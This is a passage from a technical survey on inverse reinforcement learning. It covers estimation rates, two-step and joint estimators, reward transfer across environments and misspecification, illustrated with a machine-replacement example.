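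The rate gives little information about the size of the error in any particular log. For d = 4 and β = 2, the approximation theorem allows more than 100 million non-zero weights for each small cube, and this constant grows very quickly with d. The logarithmic factors are less of a concern, because Schmidt-Hieber thinks those in the regression bound are probably an artefact of the proof, and Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, removes them for regression with a more efficient construction.

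The theorem also assumes that the analyst finds the network with the lowest loss, but gradient descent may not find it. In Schmidt-Hieber's regression bounds, the gap between the loss reached and the lowest loss adds to the error, and it determines the rate if it is larger than the statistical error. The analyst must also choose the number of non-zero weights, and the best number depends on β, which is usually unknown.

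### The lower bound

Theorem 4.10 of Belomestny and colleagues shows that no estimator can improve on this rate in the worst case. The proof constructs a large family of experts whose rewards differ but whose logs look almost the same. The experts all have the same dynamics, and each expert's reward is the compatible reward R_f for the same function f = f₀, which the analyst knows.

The construction starts from an expert who chooses actions uniformly at random. It then adds small bumps to this expert's action values, or logits. Each bump occupies a cube of side about h and has a height of order Whᵝ, since a taller one would violate the smoothness assumption. The proof also groups the actions into pairs. For each cube and pair, an expert either has a bump, which raises one action's value and lowers the other's by the same amount, or does not. This gives about k/(2hᵈ) yes-or-no questions. For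 a machine described only by its mileage, one question might be whether the owner is slightly keener than usual to replace machines that have run between 50,000 and 51,000 miles.

Consider two experts who differ in the answer to one question. Their dynamics are the same, so the KL divergence between the distributions of the whole log is the sum of the expected divergences between their choices in each period. The choices differ only in one cube, which the state occupies with probability of order hᵈ, and only for two of the k actions. The divergence for the whole log is therefore at most of order

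N · hᵈ · (1/k) · (Whᵝ/λ)².

The proof chooses h to make this at most 1/8, which requires h to be of order

(kλ²/(NW²))^(1/(2β+d)).

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most 1/4 between the two experts. Any test that uses the log to tell them apart is therefore wrong with probability at least 3/8, averaged over the two experts.

Assouad's argument applies this to all the questions at once. Given any estimated reward, the analyst can subtract the known shaping term, then subtract the average over actions in each state, and read off an answer to every question. On average, at least three-eighths of the answers are wrong for some expert in the family. Each wrong answer adds a squared error of order W²h^(2β+d)/k. Multiplying by the number of questions gives a total of order W²h^(2β), which equals

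W^(2d/(2β+d)) · (λ² k/N)^(2β/(2β+d)).

The powers of N, λ, k and W are the same as in the upper bound. So if the analyst knows the dynamics and measures error under the expert's stationary distribution, the reward can be estimated at the same rate as the log-policy. Some other indirect estimation problems are harder than the direct ones. For example, the slope of a curve is harder to estimate from noisy measurements than the curve itself.

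The bumps must not exceed λ/2, so when λ is below W, N must be at least of order k(W/λ)^(d/β). For any shorter log, the worst-case root error is at least of order λ, because extra data cannot make estimation harder. An error of that size substantially changes the odds between two actions. With two actions, β = 2 and W/λ = 10, the threshold for N is about 200 periods when d = 4 and 20 billion when d = 20, ignoring constants.

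### How closely the bounds match

The two bounds concern different rewards. In the lower bound, every expert has the same function f₀, but the function that produces the least-squares reward changes with the expert's policy. In principle, the least-squares reward could therefore be easier to estimate than the rewards in the lower bound.

A short calculation suggests that this does not change the rate in N. Let R be any compatible reward and R̂ an estimate of it. The estimate has its own soft value function and its own optimal policy. Write x for the resulting error in λ log π, v for the error in the soft value and M for the shaping operator. The Bellman equation gives

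R̂ − R = x + Mv.

Averaged over the expert's actions, x is again zero to first order. To the same order, v is therefore the discounted sum of the average reward errors along the expert's run, so ‖v‖ is at most ‖R̂ − R‖/(1 − γ). As ‖Mv‖ is at most (1 + γ)‖v‖, it follows that

‖x‖ ≤ 2 ‖R̂ − R‖ / (1 − γ).

An unusually accurate estimate of the least-squares reward would thus give an unusually accurate estimate of the log-policy, which the lower bound with f₀ = 0 rules out. The first-order approximation is adequate for this family of experts because the bumps shrink as N grows. The same argument applies to a reward with a known reference action, so changing the normalisation cannot improve the rate. But the constant in the lower bound may be only (1 − γ)²/4 times as large, which is 1/400 at γ = 0.9.

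The match in λ is less certain. Belomestny and colleagues state the upper bound with constants that do not depend on λ, but their proof holds λ fixed and lets the constants depend on it. The proof multiplies the error by powers of the floor factor log(1/α) + 2, which grows roughly as 1/λ when λ is small.

With β = 2 and d = 4, the stated formula implies that the squared reward error is proportional to λ, so halving the temperature would halve the error. If we balance the two terms again with these extra factors, the bound instead grows at least as fast as 1/√λ as λ falls. At that rate, halving the temperature raises the bound by about 41 per cent. Some of this increase may come from the proof, since the factor log(1/α) + 2 is too large when the policy error is small.

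The lower bound does not establish how the error depends on λ for nearly deterministic experts. The experts in its construction choose almost uniformly and take every action with probability at least 1/(2.718k), so they lack the rare actions that make the logarithm hard to estimate. The construction also needs more periods as λ falls. With β = 2 and d = 20, halving λ multiplies the required number of periods by 1,024.

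The mixing time τ appears only in the upper bound. With β = 2 and d = 4, increasing the mixing time from 1 to 100 raises the bound on the squared error tenfold. The lower bound assumes that the stationary density of states is bounded away from zero. A simple way to ensure this is to require the next state to have density at least q everywhere, whatever the current state and action. But the process then mixes within about 1.4/q periods, so this requirement excludes slowly mixing experts.

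The calculation behind the lower bound adds to the earlier doubt about whether τ belongs in the rate. The amount of information in the log about a bump depends on the expected number of periods in the bump's cube, whether or not they are consecutive. Slow mixing does harm if the log misses many cubes altogether, but for a fixed mixing time this becomes rare as the log grows, because the number of cubes grows more slowly than N.

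Neither theorem covers unknown dynamics. The computable estimator from the last section has a much slower guaranteed rate, and the lower bound does not show how much of that slowdown is unavoidable.

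## Rewards with few parameters: two-step and joint estimation

An analyst can avoid the slow rates for continuous states by assuming a form for the reward. The usual choice is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action,

R_θ(s,a) = θ₁ψ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dψ_d(s,a),

which leaves only the d weights θ to estimate. For the machine, the unknowns can again be the price c of a new machine and the extra cost w of running a worn one, so replacing earns −c, keeping a worn machine earns −w and keeping a good one earns zero. As before, the features identify a single reward only if no weighted sum of them is a shaping term.

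### The two-step estimator

Hotz and Miller's idea of estimating choice probabilities first leads to a simple procedure for such rewards. With λ = 1, Rawat and Rust set it out in three steps:

1. Estimate the policy π̂, for example by counting, and the dynamics if they are unknown.
2. For each feature, compute the expected discounted sum that follows each state and action if the expert then acts according to π̂. These sums solve Ψ(s,a) = ψ(s,a) + γ E[Ψ(s′,a′) | s,a]. Compute the future entropy bonus in the same way, from e(s,a) = γ E[−log π̂(a′|s′) + e(s′,a′) | s,a].
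3. Choose θ to maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions under a softmax policy with action values Ψ(s,a)·θ + e(s,a).

The second step solves d + 1 sets of linear equations, once each. The third step is an ordinary logit regression with the discounted features as regressors and e as a known offset.

With the machine owner's exact probabilities, the log-odds of replacing the machine are

- −0.844c + 0.312w − 0.181 when it is good
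- −0.688c + 1.624w − 0.362 when it is worn.

The coefficient of c is less than 1 in absolute value because replacing the machine now makes a later replacement less likely. Setting the two expressions equal to the observed log-odds, −2.197 and −0.405, gives c = 2.82 and w = 1.17, the values found earlier with these features.

Two unknown costs can fit any two replacement probabilities, so every method in this section would reproduce the observed frequencies exactly and return the same estimates. The methods differ only when the reward has fewer parameters than the policy. Suppose the analyst knows the price from an invoice, in the same units as the reward, and has to estimate only w.

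### The variance added by the first stage

Errors in π̂ carry over into the discounted features and the offset. Let F be the information matrix of the logit regression per period, and let J be the derivative of its average score with respect to the estimated probabilities. The score is the slope of the log-likelihood in θ. For a long log of N periods,

θ̂ − θ ≈ F⁻¹ [ average score + J(π̂ − π*) ],

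and the variance of θ̂ is

F⁻¹ Var[ average score + J(π̂ − π*) ] F⁻¹.

If J is zero, the variance reduces to F⁻¹/N, the usual variance of a logit estimate. If the first stage uses separate data, its error adds F⁻¹ J Var(π̂) Jᵀ F⁻¹. If both stages use the same log, the covariance between their errors also contributes to the variance.

Rawat and Rust describe the two-step estimator as less efficient than full maximum likelihood because of this first-stage noise. But J is zero for the version above, because the expert's policy maximises the soft value, so a small change in the policy around π* changes the value only to second order. Rawat and Rust cite this property in favour of nested pseudo-likelihood, a later method that repeats the two-step update, but it already holds in the first round.

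The loss does arise if the analyst computes values differently. For example, with replacement as the reference action, the difference in value between a good and a worn machine is log(q̂/p̂), where p̂ and q̂ are the estimated probabilities of replacing a good and a worn machine. No policy maximises this expression, so errors in p̂ and q̂ affect it directly. The table shows the large-sample standard deviation of the estimated running cost w for a log of 1,000 periods with known dynamics.

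| What the analyst knows and does | Standard deviation of ŵ |
|---|---|
| price unknown, any method | 0.112 |
| price known, values from the reference action | 0.131 |
| price known, values from the estimated policy | 0.054 |
| price known, full maximum likelihood | 0.054 |

When the analyst computes values from the reference action, the standard deviation would be 0.089 if the first stage were exact. First-stage noise raises it to 0.131, which is higher than if the price were unknown. A correction term like the one Adusumilli and Eckardt use can remove such effects to first order.

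### Bias in short logs

The second-order effect matters when the log is short. Under the correct reward, the expert's policy π* is optimal, so any error in π̂ lowers the computed value of a state. The shortfall is the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences from π̂ to π* along a run that follows π̂. With k actions and n visits to a state, the expected divergence there is about (k − 1)/(2n). For two actions, this is 0.025 after 20 visits and 0.001 after 500.

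These shortfalls do not average out over repeated samples. A shortfall equal across states would not affect the choice between actions, but the shortfalls are larger in states the expert rarely visits. The second stage therefore undervalues actions that lead to those states, and it distorts the weights θ to fit the expert's choices of those actions.

With a reference action, the logarithm causes a further bias, because log p̂ is on average too low by about (1 − p)/(2np), which is 0.045 for 100 visits and p = 0.1. If the data contain no replacement of a good machine, the method gives no estimate. The version that evaluates the estimated policy still works, because an action with zero probability contributes nothing to the entropy.

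### Solving the control problem inside the likelihood

Joint estimation, as in Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, also uses the assumed reward to determine the policy. A choice in one state then gives information about the policy in every other state, because the same few reward weights determine the policy in all of them.

The nested algorithm is computationally demanding because it solves the soft Bellman equation again for every candidate θ. Simple iteration of the Bellman equation converges slowly when γ is close to 1. Newton's method needs few iterations, but each one takes on the order of m³ operations for m states. In 2012, Su and Judd proposed treating the action values as extra unknowns and imposing the Bellman equation as a constraint, and they reported a large gain in speed. Rawat and Rust attribute that gain to Su and Judd's comparing their method with a nested algorithm that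 used simple iteration. With Newton's method, the nested algorithm was about as fast as Su and Judd's method, and faster on test problems with large samples.

Zeng and colleagues merged the two loops into one in 2022. Their algorithm alternates between one policy improvement and one small change to the reward, so it never fully solves the control problem for a reward it is about to discard. Oğuz and Bray (2026) removed the inner loop with a dual form of the Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust write that Oğuz and Bray report speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude and allow neural-network rewards.

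### Repeating the two-step update

Aguirregabiria and Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood, from 2002, connects two-step and joint estimation. It starts with the two-step estimate of θ and computes the softmax policy from the fitted action values. This policy replaces π̂ in the discounted features and the offset, the logit regression gives a new θ, and the cycle repeats. If the cycle converges, the final policy is optimal for the final reward. The estimate then satisfies the first-order conditions for maximum likelihood, because small changes to an optimal policy have no first-order effect on the value.

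Suppose a short log covers 20 periods with a good machine and no replacements, and 20 periods with a worn machine and eight replacements. The price is known, and the true running cost is 1.168. The two-step estimate is 1.186, while the second round and full maximum likelihood both give 1.118. The first round happens to be closer to the true cost here, but the example shows how quickly repetition approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate. The first round uses a replacement probability of zero for good machines, which is impossible under the model. The second round replaces it with 0.096, based on the price and the owner's treatment of worn machines.

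*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) expresses the methods in a common form. Each fits a softmax policy to the log, with action values that assume some policy for all later periods. The two-step method uses π̂ for those periods, nested pseudo-likelihood uses the policy from the previous round, and the nested fixed point uses the fitted policy itself. Nested pseudo-likelihood typically needs fewer than ten rounds, but it converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate only if it starts from a policy close enough to the expert's, which a short log may not provide.

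### Speed and accuracy in experiments

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* compares the two-step approach with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which solves the control problem each time it updates the reward. In the simplest task, an agent crosses a square grid to reach a target while a random wind sometimes pushes it off course. On a grid with 32 cells per side, 50 reward updates took 271 seconds with the two-step method and 584 with the maximum entropy method. With 128 cells per side, the two-step method took 3,119 seconds and the maximum entropy method took 15,062, nearly five times as long. The maximum entropy method's running time also rose steeply with the discount factor, while the two-step method's hardly changed.

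A harder task used a grid with 16 cells per side, in which each block of cells had its own reward. The two-step and maximum entropy methods both did poorly with fewer than 20 recorded trajectories, and both matched the expert with more than 60. Between 20 and 60, the maximum entropy method was clearly better. The result was similar in a task with a neural-network reward, where the maximum entropy method needed about 20 trajectories to match the expert and the two-step method needed about 40.

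Sanghvi and colleagues tested when this difference in data requirements appears. In their Obstacleworld task, three features (path, obstacle and goal) describe every state. The maximum causal entropy method did well with few trajectories, because seeing the expert avoid some obstacles was enough to learn a weight for all of them. The two-step method did poorly until it had enough data to estimate the policy in individual states, and so did nested pseudo-likelihood, even though it repeats the update.

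The advantage disappeared when the features carried less information from one state to another. In a version of Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, each of 10,000 states had its own feature. All methods did poorly with few trajectories and reached similar accuracy at about 400. In Objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects, the reward was a neural network, and the methods performed alike with any amount of data. Training times differed greatly, however.

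| Task | Maximum causal entropy | Nested pseudo-likelihood | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 10,000 states | 4,196 s | 589 s | 194 s |
| Objectworld, 256 states | 32 s | 4.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Objectworld, 1,024 states | 472 s | 30 s | 11 s |
| Objectworld, 4,096 states | 10,699 s | 341 s | 104 s |

The Objectworld rows are for four colours. The ratios probably overstate the computation that joint estimation needs, because both sets of experiments solved the control problem by simple iteration, the slow method in the comparison that Rawat and Rust criticise. The accuracy results do not depend on that choice. Joint estimation was more accurate when a few features described many states and demonstrations were scarce.

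### Min-max estimation and likelihood

Maximum causal entropy estimation can also take the min-max form described earlier, in which the loss is the best achievable return minus the average total reward of the demonstrations. For a linear reward, the fitted policy's expected feature totals equal the averages in the data, unless a limit on the weights prevents it. The best achievable return is a maximum of linear functions of the reward, so the problem is convex and a descent algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

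Sanghvi and colleagues prove that this method and the nested fixed point are equivalent for linear rewards, but their proof concerns expectations over the expert's behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows what changes in a finite sample. For any trajectory,

λ × (negative log-likelihood) = (min-max loss) + (sum of surprises),

where each surprise is the value of the state that occurred minus its expected value. The surprises average zero over all possible trajectories. They are exactly zero if the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic. They are also zero for log-policy rewards, which is why the earlier equivalence between behaviour cloning and min-max estimation holds even when the dynamics are random. In other cases, maximum likelihood and min-max estimation generally give different estimates from the same data.

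A two-period version of the machine problem shows the size of the difference. The owner starts with a good machine and faces the same costs, without discounting, and the price is again known. The min-max estimator finds the running cost that reproduces the share of runs in which the owner ends up keeping a worn machine, which is 0.38 on average. That share depends partly on how many machines happened to wear out, which gives no information about the owner's costs. Maximum likelihood uses only the owner's choices given the machine's state. For n runs, the variance of the estimated cost is about 41/n with min-max estimation and 13/n with maximum likelihood, so the min-max estimator needs about three times as many runs for the same precision.

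But random dynamics can also make the likelihood non-convex in the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a two-period example with states x and y. From x, action a always leads to y, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. In the second period, action a earns θ_x in state x and θ_y in state y, and all other rewards are zero. In the only observed trajectory, the expert starts in x, takes b, arrives in y and takes a. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at (θ_x, θ_y) = (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 at their midpoint, (−1, 3). A convex function cannot be higher at a midpoint than at both ends. It remains open whether any algorithm for random dynamics is both statistically optimal and efficient to compute.

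### The 1/n rate

Earlier guarantees for this kind of estimation had an excess loss of order 1/√n for n trajectories. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* improves this to 1/n for the min-max estimator with linear rewards and known dynamics. Let θ* be the best weights in the class, which are the true ones if the class contains the expert's reward, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ*. Once n is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ,

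(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ C · d* log(1/δ)/n + a term of order 1/n²,

where C is a numerical constant. The effective dimension d* is the trace of ΣH⁻¹, and Σ is the covariance of the feature totals across the expert's trajectories. If the dynamics are deterministic and the class contains the expert's reward, d* is λ times the number of features. Random dynamics generally make it larger, as in the two-period example, where it is 3.1 for a single feature.

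The proof uses the fact that the data enter the loss only through the average feature totals. An error in these averages adds a linear function of θ to the loss and leaves its curvature unchanged. The minimiser therefore moves by about H⁻¹ times the error. Since the error is of order 1/√n, the squared distance moved is of order 1/n. The rest of the proof shows that the curvature changes slowly enough near θ* for this approximation to hold. The policy error, measured by the KL divergence between trajectory distributions, is at most a constant multiple of the smallest value in the class plus a term of order 1/n.

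The paper also proves a lower bound that holds even if the analyst already knows that the expert's weights lie in some small region. For any estimator, some weights in that region give a squared error of at least a constant times λd/n with probability at least one half. This rate matches the upper bound for deterministic dynamics up to logarithmic factors, but the constant in the proof is about 0.00014, so the bounds do not match in size.

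### What the Hessian norm leaves out

The bound is on the Hessian norm of the error in the weights. For an error x, this norm is √(xᵀHx), where H is the Hessian of the loss. It is small when the error hardly changes the expert's behaviour, and zero when the resulting change in reward is a shaping term or affects only states and actions that no trajectory reaches. For example, an error of any size in the weight of a constant feature adds nothing to the norm. The main theorem rules out nonzero errors with zero norm by assuming that H has no zero eigenvalues, and an extension ignores them.

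Weakly identified directions are a more common difficulty. With λ = 1, the Hessian is the information that the data provide about the weights, and for one period of the machine's log it is

- 0.090 for the price
- 0.339 for the running cost
- −0.153 for the pair.

If the analyst overestimates the price by 1 and the running cost by 0.48, the Hessian norm of the error is 0.15. It rises to 0.56 if the analyst instead underestimates the running cost by the same amount. The first pair of errors makes both replacing and keeping a worn machine more expensive, so the owner's choices change less. With 1,000 periods, the expected squared Hessian norm of the error is only 0.002, but the estimated price still has a standard deviation of 0.22.

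### A joint estimator based on gradients

The methods so far need either a model of the dynamics or few enough states to solve the control problem. GLADIUS, an estimator that Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues developed in 2025, fits one function Q to logged transitions by gradient steps. It allows a nonlinear reward but requires a reference action a° whose reward g(s) is known.

With V_Q(s) for the log-sum-exp of Q in state s, the estimator combines two losses:

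- the log loss −log π_Q(a|s) of the softmax policy for Q, over all recorded actions
- the squared Bellman error, (Q(s,a°) − g(s) − γE[V_Q(s′) | s,a°])², over the periods with the reference action.

The log loss determines how action values differ within a state, and the Bellman error determines their level. To avoid the double-sampling bias, the method also trains a function ζ(s,a) to predict V_Q(s′) and subtracts γ²(V_Q(s′) − ζ(s,a))² from the squared error. The algorithm alternates between improving ζ and Q, and the estimated reward is Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a). The combined loss may not be convex, but under conditions on the function class its gradient is zero only at a global minimum, so gradient steps can still reach the best fit.

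If Q can be any function, both losses can reach their minimum at once, and with unlimited data the reward is the same as in the two-stage reference-action method. Joint fitting makes a difference when Q belongs to a restricted class, because the Bellman equation then also influences the estimated policy, and the result depends on the weight given to the Bellman error. The sieve estimator of Luo and Sang (2024), which Rawat and Rust describe, also depends on such a weight. It maximises the likelihood minus a penalty on the Bellman error, with a parametric reward and a flexible approximation to Q.

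### Choosing between the approaches

Joint estimation has the clearest advantage when a simple reward produces a complicated policy. For example, a reward with three features can produce complicated behaviour across 20 state variables. The 1/n rate does not slow as the number of state variables grows, but in the worst case the computation needed to solve the control problem grows exponentially with the number of continuous state variables. Problems with few actions may have enough structure to avoid this. If the policy has a simple form but no reward in the assumed class produces it, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends behaviour cloning for imitation.

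Two-stage estimation fits the policy without making assumptions about the reward. The analyst can check the policy on new data, improve it with a better classifier, and try several sets of features or normalisations without refitting the policy. Most versions also avoid solving a control problem.

The analyst can also impose structure on the reward after a two-stage estimate. In the machine example, the unrestricted estimates of the price and the running cost have a correlation of 0.87. If the price is known, the analyst can use the error in its estimate to correct the estimate of the running cost. This lowers the standard deviation of the running-cost estimate from 0.112 to 0.054, the same as for joint maximum likelihood. In large samples, the gain therefore comes from the assumption about the reward rather than from joint estimation. Joint estimation is more useful when the log is too short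 to give a usable policy estimate in many states, as in Obstacleworld.

Fixing the price at 10 per cent below its true value makes the estimated running cost too low by about 0.13, more than twice the estimate's standard deviation. With 1,000 periods, fixing the price gives a lower mean squared error than estimating it only if the assumed price is within about 8 per cent of the true value, and with 10,000 periods it has to be within about 2.5 per cent.

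## New environments and experts who do not fit the model

The choice of normalisation does not affect how policies compare as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. When either changes, two rewards that explain the expert equally well can predict different behaviour, however precisely the analyst has estimated them.

### A machine that wears faster

Suppose a cheaper component makes a good machine wear out in every period the owner keeps it, instead of in half of them. The rewards stay the same. The analyst knows the owner's old policy exactly and solves the soft Bellman equation again with the new dynamics.

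| Compatible reward | Predicted replacement, good | Predicted replacement, worn |
|---|---|---|
| log-policy reward | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| replacing earns zero | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| keeping earns zero | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| least squares | 0.09 | 0.44 |

To see where the gap comes from, let P′ be the new dynamics and u the log-policy reward. Adding and subtracting γP′f splits a compatible reward into three parts:

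R_f = u + [f − γP′f] + γ(P′ − P)f.

The part in brackets is a shaping term under the new dynamics, so it does not affect behaviour. The last part does. It is zero except for keeping a good machine, where it equals

0.9 × [f(worn) − ½ f(good) − ½ f(worn)] = 0.45 [f(worn) − f(good)].

This is −0.62 if replacing earns zero and +0.33 if keeping earns zero. The two rewards for keeping a good machine therefore differ by 0.96 in the new environment, and no shaping term cancels the difference. If replacing earns zero, a good machine is worth more than a worn one, so faster wear makes a new machine less attractive and the owner replaces fewer worn ones. If keeping earns zero, a worn machine is worth more, so faster wear leads the owner to replace more worn ones. The log-policy reward has f = 0, so it always predicts that nothing will change.

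Adopting a policy computed from a wrong reward can be worse than continuing with the old policy. Suppose replacing the machine really earns zero, but the owner computes a policy from the reward under which keeping it earns zero. Starting with a worn machine, an owner who adopts this policy loses 0.33 in discounted value, including the entropy bonus, compared with the best policy. Continuing with the old policy loses only 0.15.

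### Learning from two environments

Observing the same owner with both kinds of machine would determine the reward up to a constant. Each value of f(worn) − f(good) implies a different probability of replacing a worn machine in the new environment, so an observed probability of 0.31 determines this difference.

If two rewards both explain the behaviour in two environments, their difference is a shaping term in both. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is known up to a constant if the only shaping terms the environments share are constants. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that this condition is also necessary and turned it into a test that a computer can carry out. With n states, the analyst writes the shaping operator of each environment as a matrix with n columns, places the two side by side, and checks that the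 combined matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the two machines, the rank is 3, as required.

Observing experts who face the same dynamics but have different, known discount factors can also identify the reward. The condition is that the actions differ enough in the states they lead to, which again holds for the machine.

A second environment also lets the analyst test the model. With both machines, the analyst observes four replacement probabilities but has only three unknowns, the rewards up to a constant. If the model holds, an owner who replaces 31 per cent of worn machines in the new environment will replace 12 per cent of good ones. If the owner replaced 10 per cent instead, no reward would explain both policies.

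No number of environments is enough to identify the reward fully if the state includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather. A reward that depends only on the weather never affects a choice, so the analyst cannot infer it from choices and may not need it to predict behaviour. The 2022 paper shows that a reward learned from two experts is sure to give the right policy in a third environment exactly when observing a third expert there would not narrow down the reward further.

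The paper tests this in a grid world with 400 states and a wind that the agent cannot influence. Demonstrations under four wind distributions did not identify the reward, but they were enough to train an optimal agent for other wind distributions. In a model of a firm's investment, also with 400 states, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. Behaviour in a third environment was still predictable, and assuming the reward was a weighted sum of three accounting quantities identified it exactly.

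### How different the environments must be

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer, but with limited data it also matters how much the two environments differ. If a good machine that is kept always wears out in the second environment, an error of 0.01 in the observed probability of replacing a worn machine changes the inferred f(worn) − f(good) by about 0.15. If the probability of wear rises only from 0.50 to 0.55, the same error changes the inferred value by about 1.0, compared with a true value of −1.39.

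*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an extreme example with two states. The expert earns 1 per period in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In one environment the actions have no effect on the next state, and in the other they have a tiny effect. The rank condition holds, but the negative of the true reward explains both experts' behaviour almost perfectly, because their actions barely affect which state comes next. In a third environment, an agent in state 1 can decide whether to leave. An agent trained on the negative of the true reward leaves with probability 0.64, compared with 0.34 for one trained on the true reward.

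They replace the rank test with an angle θ between the two sets of shaping terms, measured after removing the constants that the sets share. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, a policy trained on that reward loses at most

ε / [c sin²(θ/2)]

in any environment with the same states and actions. The angle between the old machine and one that always wears out is 12 degrees, which makes 1/sin²(θ/2) about 86. With a wear probability of 0.55, the angle is 1.5 degrees and the factor about 5,600.

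The constant c makes the bound far too loose for practical use. With an entropy bonus, 1/c contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)λ)), where R is the largest reward the analyst allows. For R = 2.82, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, this is about 3 × 10²⁴. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their constants as large and their conditions as worst-case. Their experiments do support the role of the angle. In a grid world, they learned rewards from one expert facing a north wind and another facing an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle, and the learned reward then worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid with relabelled actions.

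*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing informative environments in which to observe the expert. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The method first observes the expert in every available environment to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on the weights that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the largest loss over the available environments is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to learn an equally transferable reward.

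When only one environment has demonstrations, the analyst must rely on a normalisation and can at most reduce the noise in the transfer. The obvious procedure estimates the normalised reward and then treats it as known when solving for the new policy, so errors in the reward directly affect the new values. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead solve the Bellman equations of both environments together. This removes the first-order effect of errors in solving the original environment's equation, though sampling noise in the transitions remains. The method requires the original data to cover the states and actions that the new policy visits. With unlimited data the two procedures give the same answer, so joint estimation cannot correct a false normalisation and, in the machine example, would only make a prediction of 0.45 more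 precise.

### The discount factor and the temperature

The formula for the compatible rewards works for any discount factor, so a single log cannot reveal how far ahead the expert looks. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* treats the discount factor as known for this reason. If replacing the machine earns zero, the reward for keeping a worn one is

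0.405 + 1.386γ.

| Assumed discount factor | Reward for keeping a worn machine | Predicted replacement of worn machines with faster wear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 1.65 | 0.31 |

All three rows fit the old behaviour exactly, but one more fact could decide between them. If the owner's accounts showed that keeping a worn machine earns 1.65 in the same units, the discount factor would have to be 0.9.

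The analyst cannot infer the temperature from the log either. A mistake here is less serious, because it multiplies every reward by the same number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But an analyst who combines data from several experts, or predicts behaviour in a new setting, must know how the temperatures compare. Otherwise the analyst might mistake a second owner's more erratic choices for a response to different dynamics. Hao and colleagues, for example, measure rewards in units of the original expert's temperature and express the new temperature relative to it.

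### Experts who are not softmax-optimal

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard models of the expert are wrong in most applications. For instance, psychologists and economists have found that people often discount hyperbolically, which gives extra weight to the immediate future, and that they care about risk as well as average reward.

A good fit cannot rule out such departures, because any policy that gives every action positive probability is compatible with some reward, however the policy arose. Suppose the machine's owner considers only the current period's reward, and replacing earns zero. The owner's rewards for keeping a good and a worn machine are then 2.20 and 0.41. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 estimates these rewards as 2.82 and 1.65, yet still reproduces every choice probability exactly.

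The mistake also affects comparisons of maintenance rules. The analyst calculates that, for a machine that starts worn, replacing it whenever it is worn gains 0.98 over never replacing it. With the owner's actual rewards, discounted at 0.9, the gain is 9.58. Every compatible reward gives the same 0.98, so a wrong normalisation would not affect the comparison, but a wrong model of the owner still can.

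Data on the faster-wearing machine would show the owner still replacing 40 per cent of worn machines instead of the predicted 31. The analyst would then know that an assumption was wrong, but not which one. She could keep the discount factor of 0.9 and drop the assumption that replacing has zero reward, since the log-policy reward fits both environments.

### How sensitive the reward is to small mistakes

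Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask whether a nearly correct model of the expert guarantees a nearly correct reward. They first remove from each reward everything that does not affect how it ranks policies, including its scale. The distance between two rewards then runs from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order.

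By this measure, no model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward is robust to small errors in the policy. Suppose an owner replaces machines with probability 0.499 in both states, and the analyst estimates 0.501. The two log-policy rewards are at distance 1, because one slightly favours keeping and the other slightly favours replacing. The earlier error bounds still hold, because they measure error in units of reward, and that error is only about 0.004 in each entry. The distance is large because it ignores scale and the owner is almost indifferent. The result is therefore a concern when the expert has weak preferences, but it has little bearing on an owner who keeps nine good machines out of ten.

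Two other theorems concern errors in the discount factor and in the dynamics. However small the error, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be 0.5 or more, which means an angle of at least 60 degrees between them. The theorem on dynamics allows rewards to depend on the next state. For example, the owner might receive 1,000 if a good machine wears out after being kept and pay 1,000 if it does not. When the probability of wear is 1/2, these amounts average zero and do not affect behaviour. When it is 0.55, they average 100 and outweigh all other rewards.

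In the machine example, such mistakes do little harm if the analyst has good reason to set the reward for replacing at zero and to let rewards depend only on the state and action. Using a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 changes the estimated rewards by at most 0.014, and using a wear probability of 0.55 instead of 0.5 changes them by at most 0.06. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, provided that the restricted set contains the true reward.

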